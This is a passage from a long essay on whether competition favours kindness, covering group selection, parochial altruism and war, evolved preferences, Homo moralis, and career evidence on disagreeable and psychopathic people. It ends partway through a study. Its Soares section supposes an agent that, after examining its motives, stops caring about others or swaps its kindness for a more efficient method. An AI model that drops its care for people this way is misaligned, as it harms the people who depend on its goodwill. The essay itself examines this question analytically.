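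### People whose support nobody needs

Coalitions protect a person only if somebody gains by having that person as an ally. Suppose a woman with a strength of 1 joins the three men with strengths of 4, 3 and 3. The two weaker men can still beat her and the strongest man by 6 to 5, and the strongest man and either weaker man can still beat her and the other weaker man by 7 to 4. Since her help never changes who wins, nobody needs to offer her anything for it. A second woman of the same strength would change this, because the two women and the strongest man could then hold the other two men to a draw at 6 to 6.

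Macaques seem to choose their allies in a similar way. *Male social bonds and rank predict supporter selection in cooperative aggression* (Young, Majolo and colleagues, 2014) found that wild male Barbary macaques turned down requests for help from low-ranking males and from males they had only weak bonds with. Low-ranking males without friends are therefore the least likely to get a coalition, although they need one most.

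Boehm's foragers could restrain a bully because their power was roughly equal. Individuals could differ in strength, but no one could defeat all the others, and most adults could contribute a weapon, their support or a threat to leave. The group would have no way to make someone behave well if he could do without their help and had nothing to fear from their combined resistance.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak ever to resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people in dealing with them. He added that humans are plainly in this position towards animals.

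People now kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens. No coalition of hens can threaten a farmer, and he doesn't need their consent to take their eggs. Some countries have banned the smallest cages because enough voters and shoppers cared about hens to demand it.

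## Groups that cooperate inside and fight outside

Foragers who join forces against a bully may also fight another band together. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin suggested that a tribe with many courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would defeat other tribes and spread. But he also saw that the bravest men die most often, so cowards in the same tribe should leave more children.

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it costs the actor offspring and gives others more, whatever the motive. Such behaviour can spread through multilevel selection, which is selection between groups as well as between the individuals inside them. Suppose two groups have 100 members each. Everyone has 10 offspring plus 5 times the group's share of altruists, and altruists have 1 fewer than that:

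| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruists at the start** | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| **Offspring per altruist** | 13 | 10 | |
| **Offspring per other member** | 14 | 11 | |
| **Altruists among the offspring** | 1,040 of 1,320 (78.8%) | 200 of 1,080 (18.5%) | 1,240 of 2,400 (51.7%) |

Altruists lose ground in both groups, but their share of the whole population rises because the group with more altruists has more offspring.

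The general form of this calculation is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. For groups of equal size:

change in the altruists' share = cov(*W*, *p*)/*W̄* + mean(*W* × Δ*p*)/*W̄*

For each group, *W* is the average number of offspring, *p* is the share of altruists and Δ*p* is the change in that share. *W̄* is the average number of offspring for the whole population. The first term measures selection between groups and the second measures selection within them. In the example, selection between groups adds 3.0 percentage points and selection within them removes 1.3.

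The gain is temporary if the two groups never split or mix. Altruists reach about 59 per cent of the population after eight generations and then decline towards zero, because their share of the larger group keeps falling. Altruism lasts only if something keeps creating new differences between groups.

The groups also have to differ a great deal. Let *F* be the share of the variation that lies between groups. With this kind of payoff, altruism spreads if *F* times the benefit is greater than the cost. In the example, *F* is 0.36 and the benefit is 5, which gives 1.8 against a cost of 1. If the groups had started with 55 and 45 per cent altruists, *F* would have been 0.01, and altruists would have fallen to 48 per cent overall. *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, by the economist Samuel Bowles (2009), gives a median *F* of about 0.075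 for genetic differences between hunter-gatherer populations. At that level, the benefit must be more than 13 times the cost. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles works, biologists doubted that altruism could evolve this way mainly because they thought human groups were too alike genetically.

### War between bands

War might provide benefits that large, since a few more brave fighters can decide whether a whole group survives. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) tested this by simulating 20 groups of 26 adults. Each adult was either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant. Altruists gave up something of their own to provide a benefit their whole group shared. Tolerant people gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant outsiders. Only parochial altruists fought, because the other parochial people would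 not risk their lives for the group.

Groups with many parochial members were more likely to have hostile encounters, and those encounters were more likely to become wars when one side had a much larger share of fighters. Each war killed 14 per cent of the fighters. If the side with more fighters won, many of the losing side's survivors died too, and the winners' children took their places. Most of the time, someone who switched to being a parochial altruist would still have had fewer offspring.

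The simulated population spent most of its time near one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruists** | about 15% | about 85% |
| **Parochial people** | about 15% | about 85% |
| **People who were both** | 4% | 67% |
| **Hostile encounters between groups** | 24% | 75% |

The population could move from the peaceful state to the warlike one in less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike state, war killed 3.6 per cent of people in each generation, less than a third of what Choi and Bowles took to be the rate among early foragers. Wars were most frequent when between 40 and 70 per cent of people were parochial altruists. Above 70 per cent, groups were often too evenly matched to fight.

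Parochial altruists are generous to their own group but attack outsiders without provocation. Tolerant altruists come closest to being nice to everyone, but they were rare in both states. In the peaceful state, most people left outsiders alone but did nothing for their own group.

The simulation put tolerant altruists at a disadvantage, however, because Choi and Bowles deliberately left out peaceful growth. A group that conquered nobody stayed the same size no matter how productive its members were, whereas in the two-group example the more altruistic group grew faster without attacking anyone. The simulation therefore shows that war can sustain altruism, but not that war is necessary for it.

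### Whether ancestral war was deadly enough

Bowles later calculated the largest cost that an altruistic trait could have and still spread through war:

largest cost = 2*kλ* × (*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*)

Here *k* is the chance that a group fights a war to the death in a given generation, and *n* is the number of adults in the group. *λ* measures how much a larger share of altruists improves a group's chance of winning. Since each such war destroys one of the two groups, *k* is twice the share of deaths that war causes.

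Bowles applied the formula to three peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, with *F* at 0.04, *λ* at 2 and *n* at 26:

| | Deaths caused by war | Largest cost of altruism |
|---|---|---|
| **Murngin** | 21% | 13.3% |
| **Tiwi** | 10% | 6.4% |
| **Anbara** | 4.5% | 2.9% |

Without competition between groups, altruists who had 3 per cent fewer offspring would fall from 90 per cent of a group to 10 per cent in 150 generations. So even the war deaths of the relatively peaceful Anbara could have supported a kind of altruism that put the altruist at a fairly large disadvantage.

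These results depend heavily on *λ*, which Bowles had to assume because, as he acknowledges, nobody can measure it for hunter-gatherers. A value of 2 means a group with 10 percentage points more altruists than its opponent wins 60 per cent of the time. If altruists made half as much difference in battle, every cost in the table would be half as large.

The death rates are uncertain too. Across 15 sets of archaeological remains and 8 recent peoples, Bowles found that war caused an average of 14 per cent of deaths. The archaeological figures ranged from none at Gobero in Niger to 46 per cent at one cemetery in Nubia. Researchers may be more likely to publish reports of skeletons with wounds, which would make war look more common than it was. But many wounds leave no mark on the skeleton. Fewer than a third of the arrow wounds that US Army surgeons treated during the Indian Wars involved bone.

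A skeleton with an arrowhead in it may also belong to someone whose own neighbours killed him. In 2013, Douglas Fry, who disputed Chagnon's figures for the Yanomamö, and Patrik Söderberg examined killings in 21 mobile foraging societies. They found that lone individuals had committed more than half of the killings, and classed only a minority as war. If half the deaths that Bowles attributes to war were murders within the group, the largest cost would again be half as large.

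### Kinship and self-interest

Other critics accept the arithmetic but explain it by kinship. People in the same band tend to share more genes than strangers do, so someone who helps the band is often helping relatives. If *F* stands for relatedness, the condition that *F* times the benefit must exceed the cost is Hamilton's rule for helping kin. Bowles describes his condition as the group version of that rule, so to that extent the two sides are describing the same process in different terms.

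The disagreement about self-interest is more substantial, because a man who gains by fighting is not an altruist. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* argues that models in which each raider pursues his own interests explain the raids of foragers and chimpanzees well. The large families of the Nyangatom elders who were the most prolific raiders fit this view. Reciprocity could also give a man a selfish reason to fight. If he refuses, others may stop sharing food with him, so he may lose more by staying at home than by fighting. If so, people can learn to cooperate inside their group without any selection between groups.

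*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now find the genetic version of Choi and Bowles's theory implausible. The paper tests a cultural version, in which people's attitudes change within a lifetime or a few generations. It measures altruism by asking people to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by asking them to divide money between a member of their own group and an outsider.

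One test involved 193 fans of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, two rival German football clubs. Each fan could keep some money or spend it to benefit two fellow supporters and harm three fans of the other club. Fans who were more altruistic spent more on this conflict, as did fans who were more parochial.

But fans who were more generous to their own side also tended to be fairer to the other. Across five studies with 1,121 participants, people were generous and treated both groups equally in 43 per cent of the measurements, and were generous but mildly favoured their own group in 14 per cent. Those who treated both groups equally resemble the tolerant altruists who were rare in both of Choi and Bowles's states. Dividing small sums of money is much less dangerous than going to war, and modern Germans and Americans may differ from ancient foragers. Still, the results suggest that people can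 be kind to insiders without being hostile to outsiders.

### The spread of large states

Selection between groups works better on customs than on genes, because customs differ more from group to group and a conquered people can adopt the winners' customs. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, used this idea to explain where large states arose in Africa and Eurasia. In their simulation, societies gained and lost institutions that helped large numbers of people cooperate. Where cavalry and other military technology spread from the Eurasian steppe, war became more intense, and societies with more of these institutions were more likely to survive. The simulation explained up to 65 per cent of the variation in where large states had existed over 3,000 years, compared with 16 per cent without the spread of military technology.

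Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, points out that the model had steppe peoples exerting military pressure everywhere from 1500 BC, which is too early. It also produced thousands of tiny, short-lived states that historians have no record of, and it didn't reproduce the sudden growth of the largest states after 600 BC.

In Bennett's own model, every state is equally well run, although some have more efficient armies. Warriors cooperate as long as there is land to conquer. When expansion stops, their numbers keep growing until they fight each other over what the farmers produce, and the state splits in a civil war. The new states have different centres, so they can reach land that the old one could not, and states spread. If Bennett is right, large states could have spread without better institutions replacing worse ones, and cooperation among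 warriors would depend on having outsiders to conquer.

Later statistical tests support the importance of both war and farming. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution*, found that how long a region had practised farming also mattered. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity in human history*, compared more than 100,000 combinations of possible causes. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

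None of this shows that the winning societies were kind. An empire can coordinate a million people through taxes, slavery and fear. Larger and more complex societies also don't seem to treat their enemies much better. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* reports that across cultures, a society's complexity does not strongly predict whether it spares the people it fights.

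### Growth without conquest

Cooperative groups can also grow because people want to join them. Suppose two towns have 1,000 people each, and people keep their bargains in one and cheat in the other. If 5 per cent of those left in the dishonest town move to the honest one every year, after 14 years the honest town will have about 1,510 people and the dishonest one 490. The honest town has grown without harming anyone. But if the newcomers keep cheating, about a third of its people will be cheats.

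A dishonest town might instead copy the honest town's rules, and then nobody would have to move. Copying them is hard, because rules need courts, officials and habits of obedience to support them. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that many societies have shrunk because they failed to develop the institutions they needed to control larger areas.

Scott Alexander defends this peaceful route in "In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization" (2014). He was answering a critic who thought that people fighting for an important cause should lie, insult and silence their opponents if it works, since the other side will do the same. Alexander argues that both sides can gain by agreeing to give up a weapon. In his example, Catholics and Protestants first agree to stop killing each other, and later to stop using the government to ban each other's worship.

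Such agreements don't always need an authority to enforce them. English and German soldiers left their trenches during the First World War to celebrate Christmas together. Alexander says he doesn't fully understand how these norms begin, but he thinks they last because people inherit them and punish the occasional offender. Communities that keep them are also more pleasant, so outsiders join and accept the rules. He therefore worries less about open enemies than about members who claim to argue honestly and then lie.

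Alexander also claims that liberals almost always win in the end. As evidence, he quotes a reactionary blogger who complained that the left had won the English Civil War, the American Revolution, the American Civil War and both world wars. But the winners of those wars had armies, so they are better examples of groups that cooperate inside and fight outside. Early Christianity, another of his examples, spread for nearly three centuries without an army, but once Christians controlled the Roman Empire, they banned the worship of other gods.

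Alexander's other examples include Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Aung San Suu Kyi, but he does not count the peaceful movements that failed. He concedes that nonviolent resistance did little for Jews under the Nazis, and that his approach works only where people already have some civilized norms. Aung San Suu Kyi is a weaker example than she was in 2014, because Myanmar's army overthrew her government in 2021 and imprisoned her.

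Even a peaceful community has to be harsh sometimes. In "Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness" (2016), Alexander gives the examples of taking away a persistent drunk driver's licence and arresting a rancher who refuses on principle to pay taxes. He accepts such measures when a community agrees on them, but not when individuals decide for themselves whom to punish.

Competition between groups therefore favours niceness towards insiders much more clearly than niceness in general. A group that wants recruits has a reason to treat possible members well, but not outsiders whom it would rather rob or enslave. It may also attack people first and admit them later. After Rome defeated a league of Latin cities in 338 BC, it gave citizenship to many of their inhabitants, who then fought in its wars against others.

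## Whether benevolent motives cost their holder

Most of the results so far are about how people act, so they hold whether or not those people care about others. For example, after 338 BC a Latin could become a Roman citizen whether the senators who admitted him cared about him or only wanted another soldier. But a benevolent person still seems to be at a disadvantage, because she keeps helping when it no longer benefits her, whereas a selfish person would stop.

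Economists study this with the "indirect evolutionary approach", which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992. In these models, people do whatever they most want, which may include taking revenge or making someone else happy, but how fast each type of person spreads depends only on the material points its members earn. A man who would rather lose a point than see his friend lose five will give up the point, and that loss counts against him.

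People who want only points for themselves often don't end up with the most, because what a person wants can change how others treat him.

### Guilt that others can see

Suppose that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, some people would feel guilty about betraying a cooperator, and the guilt would be as bad for them as losing 3 points. Betrayal would then be worth 5 − 3, or 2 points, to them, which is less than the 3 they get from mutual cooperation. They would feel no guilt about defecting against a defector.

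If everyone can see who is prone to guilt, two guilt-prone people can safely cooperate and get 3 points each. A guilt-prone person who meets a selfish one knows that he will defect, so she defects too, and both get 1. If a share *p* of the population is guilt-prone, guilt-prone people average 1 + 2*p* points and selfish people average 1, so guilt-proneness spreads.

If nobody can see who is prone to guilt, a guilt-prone person will cooperate only when more than half the population is like her, because otherwise she is too likely to meet a selfish person. When the guilt-prone cooperate, they average 3*p* points and selfish people average 4*p* + 1, where *p* is the guilt-prone share of the population. Selfish people therefore spread until the guilt-prone make up only half the population. After that, everyone defects and gets 1 point. The guilt-prone don't die out, because their guilt no longer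 affects what they do.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved a general version of this in *Evolution of Preferences*. When players can see what their opponents want, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma means mutual cooperation. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could get more points by changing only his own move. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection.

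Even a small chance of recognising someone's motives can upset mutual defection. Suppose a few newcomers join a population of defectors and cooperate only when they recognise another newcomer. They do so in one out of ten meetings with each other. Against a defector, a newcomer gets 1 point, the same as another defector would. But two newcomers average 1.29 points with each other, because at least one of them cooperates in 19 per cent of their matches.

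The clue has to be informative, though. A minister may learn more about a colleague from one intercepted letter than from many handshakes. *A note on evolution of preferences* shows that if clues reveal almost nothing, outcomes such as mutual defection stay stable no matter how often people receive those clues.

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that honest people can find each other through their emotions, because blushing at a lie or showing sympathy in one's face is hard to fake. But looking closely takes time and effort. Suppose checking takes half a point off an honest person's score and lets her deal only with other honest people. She then gets 2.5 points, compared with an average of 3*p* if she trusts everyone, where *p* is now the share of honest people. Checking is worthwhile only when fewer than five people in six are honest. While honest people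 check, cheats can deal only with each other and get 1 point. When nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking and cheats prosper again. The population therefore settles at about five honest people for every cheat.

On this account, the benefits of kindness make up for its disadvantages, but kindness never eliminates ruthlessness. The account also assumes that cheats can't learn to fake the signs of honesty. A cheat who could fake them would get 5 points from every honest person he met.

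### Threats

Guilt helps its holder by taking away an option. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can often gain by binding themselves to do something that would otherwise be against their interests. Anger can bind people too. In one of Frank's examples, a thief wants a briefcase worth $200, and its owner would lose $300 in earnings if he went to court to get it back. If the thief knows that the owner cares only about money, he can safely take it. If he knows that the owner would sue out of anger, he leaves it alone, and the owner keeps the briefcase without losing the $300.

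Güth and Yaari showed how a taste for punishing unfair treatment could spread. Suppose one person proposes how to split 10 points, and another can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. A selfish responder accepts 2 points because it is more than nothing. A vengeful responder would rather get nothing than accept 2, and a proposer who can see this will offer her 5. If proposers can't tell who is vengeful, they offer everyone 2 as long as vengeful people are rare, and the vengeful end up with nothing. Once more than three in eight responders are vengeful, proposers earn more on average by offering everyone 5. Selfish responders then benefit from the willingness of others to reject low offers, though they would never reject one themselves.

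A credible bully can gain in the same way. In the earlier hawk-dove game, where the prize is worth 4 points and an injury takes away 10, sensible people back down from someone they know will always fight, so he gets the whole prize. If sensible people average 1.2 points with each other, bullies spread until they make up about 48 per cent of the population.

A bully who fought everyone except his own kind would do better still. He would get as much from outsiders as any other bully, but he would share the prize with his own kind. That would give him 2 points from each such meeting, whereas ordinary bullies average −3 with each other. Bullies like him would eventually replace everyone else, and then nobody would fight. That outcome is efficient, as Dekel and colleagues' theorem requires, but they would have reached it by bullying everyone who was different.

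*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) similarly finds that selection need not favour either pure selfishness or a pure concern for efficiency when people choose whom to deal with. If people can't see each other's preferences, the type that keeps its advantage combines a concern for efficiency with parochialism, a kind of selfishness on behalf of one's own group.

Selection doesn't always favour kindness, even when people can see each other's motives. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* notes that selection may favour a wish to reduce other people's fitness as well as a wish to increase it. It also criticises most models of this type for assuming that people always reach an equilibrium, given what they want. That assumption sometimes fails, as when two bullies misjudge each other and both get hurt.

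### *Homo moralis*

Selfishness can lose even when motives are completely hidden, as long as people tend to meet others like themselves. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which motives selection would favour in that case. They found a type that gives some weight to its own points and some to a moral question: what would happen if everyone did the same? In a two-player game, such a person tries to maximise:

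(1 − κ) × (her own points) + κ × (the points she would get if the other player made the same choice)

Alger and Weibull call κ the degree of morality. A person with a κ of 0 is selfish, while a person with a κ of 1 always follows the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. This resembles Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims they could will as universal laws.

Suppose she plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with someone who she knows will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 3 to her. Defecting gets her 5 points, but she gives weight κ to the 1 point she would get if both defected, so defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ. If she can't randomize between the two moves, she cooperates once κ reaches one half.

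Alger and Weibull proved that, under fairly general conditions, selection favours the degree of morality that equals the population's assortment. They measure assortment by how much more likely people are to meet a given type if they belong to it than if they don't. It is 0 when people meet at random and one half when siblings deal only with each other. A rare newcomer meets his own type with a probability equal to the assortment, and otherwise meets residents. If the residents' degree of morality also equals the assortment, they already make the choice that would earn such a newcomer the most points, so the newcomer can't do better by behaving differently.

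Alger and Weibull also let players cooperate with some probability instead of choosing one move outright. With the usual payoffs, their formula gives:

| Assortment and degree of morality | Chance of cooperating | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.40 | 43% | 2.10 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 2.56 |
| 0.67 or more | 100% | 3.00 |

In the hawk-dove game, a degree of morality of one half reduces the chance of fighting from 40 per cent to 13 per cent.

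Morality has no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma until assortment exceeds 0.25, because below that level a moral person defects like a selfish one. Tit for tat needed only about 0.05, but its players expected to meet again. Genes alone would rarely provide enough assortment to make morality an advantage in a single round. Bowles gives a median genetic difference between hunter-gatherer populations of about 0.075. Customs could provide more assortment if people mostly copy and deal with their neighbours.

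*Homo moralis* isn't necessarily benevolent, since she considers what would happen to her own points if others acted as she does. But this difference doesn't affect behavior in the prisoner's dilemma when people play with their own kind. Those who count each of their partner's points as half of one of their own cooperate exactly as often as those with a degree of morality of one half.

In other situations the difference matters. Suppose two engineers are each designing half of a bridge. If both use metres, they get 2 points each, and if both use feet, they get 1 each. If they use different units, the halves don't fit and both get nothing. One has already built his half in feet. A kind colleague would use feet too, because that is now best for both, but a completely moral colleague would use metres, because that would be best if both did it.

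The theorem also assumes a large population. In a small one, rare newcomers can meet their own kind less often than chance, which is why spite is advantageous in Schaffer's model. A moral politician with only one rival left can't expect assortment to offer much protection.

### Competition as the origin of kindness

In his talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) points out that fierce competition produced humans and their values. If competition always destroyed kindness, there would be no kind people. He concludes that something must be wrong with the model in Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch".

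Millidge's explanation is that cooperation is a strong way to compete. People who form a group can overpower people who fight alone, and friends help each other through bad times. Groups must also deal with members who cheat. Anger makes people punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone becoming too powerful. Over many generations, societies turned these feelings into ideas they could teach to children, such as duty, honour and charity. On this view, kindness is useful even when life is hard. Millidge argues that when competition relaxes, traits mostly drift at random, and the results are more likely to be strange than good.

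He doesn't think that competition always works this way. Besides roughly equal power, his main conditions are:

- People can gain from trade, so that one person's gain isn't always another's loss.
- They can remember how others behaved and pass on reputations.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- Cheating is possible, but others can detect and punish it.
- Nobody can calculate exactly when cheating would pay.

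The last condition is the most unusual. Millidge sees rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts. Stealing usually goes badly for the thief, and working out the exceptions is hard, so it is easier never to steal. Suppose a merchant makes 1,000 deals and could safely cheat in 10 of them, gaining 2 points each time. If she loses 0.05 points per deal working out whether cheating is safe, she loses 50 points to gain 20 and would do better to be honest every time. If she loses only 0.01 points per deal, she loses 10 to gain 20 and would do better to cheat in those 10 deals.

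Millidge accepts that beings who could do such calculations easily might still cooperate, but without values in the moral philosopher's sense. They would keep calculating the best moment to defect, although that moment might never come. Many human values would also lose their purpose if perfect monitoring made cheating impossible, because people would no longer need them to restrain cheats.

Kind people exist, so competition does not always eliminate kindness. Their existence is much weaker evidence that competition favours kindness in general, because competition also produced male fig wasps that fight each other over females, and humans who are good at planned violence. One commenter on the talk adds that humans have mostly been good to humans of similar power, and that their treatment of other species is not encouraging.

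### Useful cooperation and real friendship

Another commenter on Millidge's talk argues that it conflates two distinctions. The first is between valuing friendship for its own sake and acting like a friend because it helps you get something else. The second applies only to people who act like friends because it is useful, and separates those who do so out of habit from those who work out each time whether it is still useful. Millidge's shortcuts are habits, and the commenter thinks habits are fragile. As a child he learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped when asking was no longer useful. He also points out that anyone who puts on high heels quickly learns a new way of walking. He argues that people who cooperate out of habit will likewise betray their allies once they notice that cooperation is no longer useful, only a little later than people who calculate every time.

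The commenter doesn't count either kind of cooperation as real friendship. He agrees with Millidge that easy conditions don't reliably produce goodness, but he thinks competition doesn't either. Like Carlsmith, he thinks no other natural force does. A third commenter compares such cooperators to corporations, which have reputations and can keep agreements but aren't valued by anyone for their own sake, and says a world containing only them would be dead.

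*Response to nostalgebraist* also uses companies to show that cooperation doesn't require kindness. It answers a blogger who could not imagine highly intelligent beings failing to notice that constantly undercutting each other was a bad idea. The essay agrees that they would notice, but argues that they could cooperate without caring about each other. Large American companies rarely care about each other's profits, yet they routinely work together, relying on detailed contracts, collateral, audited accounts and inquiries about a partner's record.

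These substitutes have costs. The essay concedes that companies which cared about each other to the right degree could save on lawyers, who have to get involved whenever circumstances change. It also mentions that in countries without reliable courts, people drink together and meet each other's families before starting a joint business. Frank's theory would predict this, because a partner's motives matter much more when no court will enforce the deal, so people look for signs that he would feel bad about cheating them.

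Frank's theory also partly answers the commenter. People who cooperate only for their own advantage stop when the advantage ends, so others have good reason to look for partners who will stay loyal after that point. Real friendship can therefore help a person precisely because it sometimes leads her to act against her interests. She loses something each time, but she may gain more from people who would never have trusted a calculating partner.

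Loyalty matters most when nobody can enforce it later, which is also when misjudging someone's motives does the most harm. A dying king with a young heir needs a regent who loves the boy, because the king won't be there to punish a betrayal. According to later chroniclers, Edward IV of England chose his brother Richard, who had been loyal to him for years. Edward died in April 1483. By the end of June, Richard had taken the throne, and Edward's two sons soon disappeared.

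### How accidental human kindness is

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a different reason to doubt that competition leads to kindness. "Niceness is unnatural" (2022) first sets out evidence on the other side. If a small change to human psychology could make people much better at reproducing, it would probably have spread by now, yet most people aren't sociopaths. People can often detect cheats, and can often tell when someone wants to make a deal with them but doesn't care about them. In present human societies, caring about others in a way they can easily verify seems useful.

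Soares replies that kindness evolved because it was useful, probably for forming alliances, and that other traits could serve the same purpose. An agent could build a long record of honesty, or have a mind that others can easily read. Two allies could even merge into one agent, if they were able to.

Soares thinks that even among agents who came to care about their allies, the details could vary enormously. They might differ in how many of their allies' goals they adopt, how quickly they lose patience, and which kinds of cheating they notice. Humans may feel other people's pain partly because they use the same parts of the brain to imagine others and to understand themselves. A mind with a different design might learn to predict pain perfectly without being troubled by it. If enough of these details were different, humans might not recognise the result as kindness.

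Soares also worries about how an agent might change its motives after examining them. It might notice that it is kind to people in front of it but not to people far away. It could resolve the conflict by caring about everyone, or by ceasing to care about anyone. If it decided that its kindness was only a crude way of keeping allies, it might replace that kindness with a more efficient method. People also revise their motives. Someone who enjoys mocking his opponents but has a small doubt about it may eventually act on the doubt and stop.

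This last argument is weaker for an agent that already values other people's welfare for its own sake. A mother who learns that evolution gave her maternal love because it helped her genes spread doesn't usually conclude that she should stop loving her children. If she could rewrite her mind, her love would give her a reason to keep that love. Soares's argument applies better to an agent whose kindness is still half-formed, or who has never decided which of its conflicting motives to keep.

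Soares mostly discusses how likely kindness is to arise, not how much it disadvantages those who have it. Wings in birds, bats and insects have quite different origins, but a bird's wing isn't a handicap just because evolution could have built it another way. His list of substitutes for kindness is relevant to that disadvantage, though, because allies who can check an agent's accounts or read its mind have less reason to prefer a kind agent to a reliable selfish one. The kind agent then still gives things up by being generous, but no longer gets extra trust in return.

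## Evidence from careers, regimes and wars

An employer can audit a manager's accounts but can't observe her intentions, so she may still win extra trust by being kind. She may also lose promotions to a rival who frightens people. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Researchers have looked for evidence in offices, dictatorships and wars, although their measures usually overlap only partly with niceness or ruthlessness.

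### Who rises at work

Examples of powerful bullies are weak evidence that bullying helps people rise, because power can make people behave worse. A manager who shouts at his staff may have started only after his promotion. A better test measures people's personalities before they have any power and then follows all of them, including those who never get promoted.

*People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies of this kind. In the first, students at three American universities filled in personality questionnaires between 1999 and 2008. In 2018, an average of 14 years later, 457 of them reported how much influence they had at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked in their organisation.

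Disagreeable people, who tend to be quarrelsome, cold and selfish, had no clear advantage. People one standard deviation more disagreeable than average had 0.045 standard deviations more power (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.14). The figure for extraversion was 0.25. Disagreeableness didn't clearly help people in harsh workplaces either.

The second study followed 214 other former students and asked 540 of their coworkers to rate them. Again, disagreeableness did not predict power. The ratings suggest why:

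| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| **Intimidating others** | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| **Caring for and helping others** | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| **Building alliances and using influence** | 0.49 | −0.09 |
| **Doing the job well** | 0.45 | −0.11 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they also helped others less, which was associated with having less power. The two effects roughly cancelled out. But a person who intimidated rivals and was generous to allies might get both benefits. The coworkers also rated behaviour and power at the same time, so some people may have been helpful because they already had the power to help.

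Both samples had few very ruthless people. In the first study, the average disagreeableness score was about 2.2 on a five-point scale, and someone two standard deviations above average scored only about 3.4. Participants in the second study chose which coworkers would rate them, so a bully could have chosen his friends. Most of these participants were in their thirties or early forties, when few people have reached the top of a large organisation.

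Small average effects can matter more at the top. Suppose power follows a bell curve and the true effect of disagreeableness is 0.14, the upper end of the first study's range. Someone two standard deviations above average in disagreeableness would then be about twice as likely as an average person to reach the top 1 per cent. With an effect of 0.045, that person would be about a quarter more likely to do so, and at the lower end of the range, about a fifth less likely. The study makes a large advantage in ordinary careers improbable, but it doesn't settle whether disagreeableness helps people reach the top of the biggest companies.

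Agreeableness may affect pay differently from power. According to Fast Company, research by Timothy Judge and colleagues found that in many settings, agreeable people's kindness and trust had little relation, or even a negative one, to their income and advancement. An agreeable person might ask for smaller raises without having any less say in decisions. As Anderson and colleagues point out, a lawyer can earn a great deal and have little power in her own firm.

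### Psychopathy and leadership

Psychopathy is closer to ruthlessness than ordinary disagreeableness is. It combines callousness and a lack of guilt with boldness and impulsiveness, and people can have it to different degrees. Landay, Harms and Crede (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined the results of 92 samples to see how psychopathic tendencies relate to becoming a leader and to leading well:

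| | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Becoming a leader** | Weak positive | Weak positive | Almost none |
| **Leading effectively** | Weak negative | Weak positive | Negative |
| **Inspiring followers** | Moderate negative | Negative | Negative |

Someone may therefore win a job partly because of traits that make him worse at it. A hiring committee sees his boldness in an interview, and his staff discover his callousness later. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms say that employees strongly disliked leaders with psychopathic tendencies. They also found signs that leaders with moderate levels of these tendencies might be the most effective, perhaps because boldness helps with difficult decisions.

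The advantage in becoming a leader was small. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence that psychopaths fill every executive suite. But many of the underlying studies can't show whether the personality or the position came first. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of research on dark personality traits at work, notes that most studies survey people once and rely on what they report about themselves. Skilled manipulators might lie in those reports.

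A newer analysis makes psychopathy look more harmful to a career. Roth and Klehe (2025), in *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks*, combined results for 49,350 people and found that those with more psychopathic tendencies did their jobs substantially worse, helped colleagues less and misbehaved more. The effects were mostly stronger for secondary psychopathy (impulsiveness and hostility) than for primary psychopathy (coldness and manipulation). This fits Wrangham's idea that hot-tempered bullies do worse than patient conspirators. But bad work doesn't always prevent promotion, especially if a manipulator can blame someone else for it.

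### Fear and respect

People gain influence both by being feared, which psychologists call dominance, and by being respected for their skill, which they call prestige. In *Two Ways to the Top*, Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013) put 191 students into 36 groups of strangers and gave each group 20 minutes to rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each student had already ranked the items alone, so the researchers could measure a student's influence by how closely the group's ranking matched that student's own.

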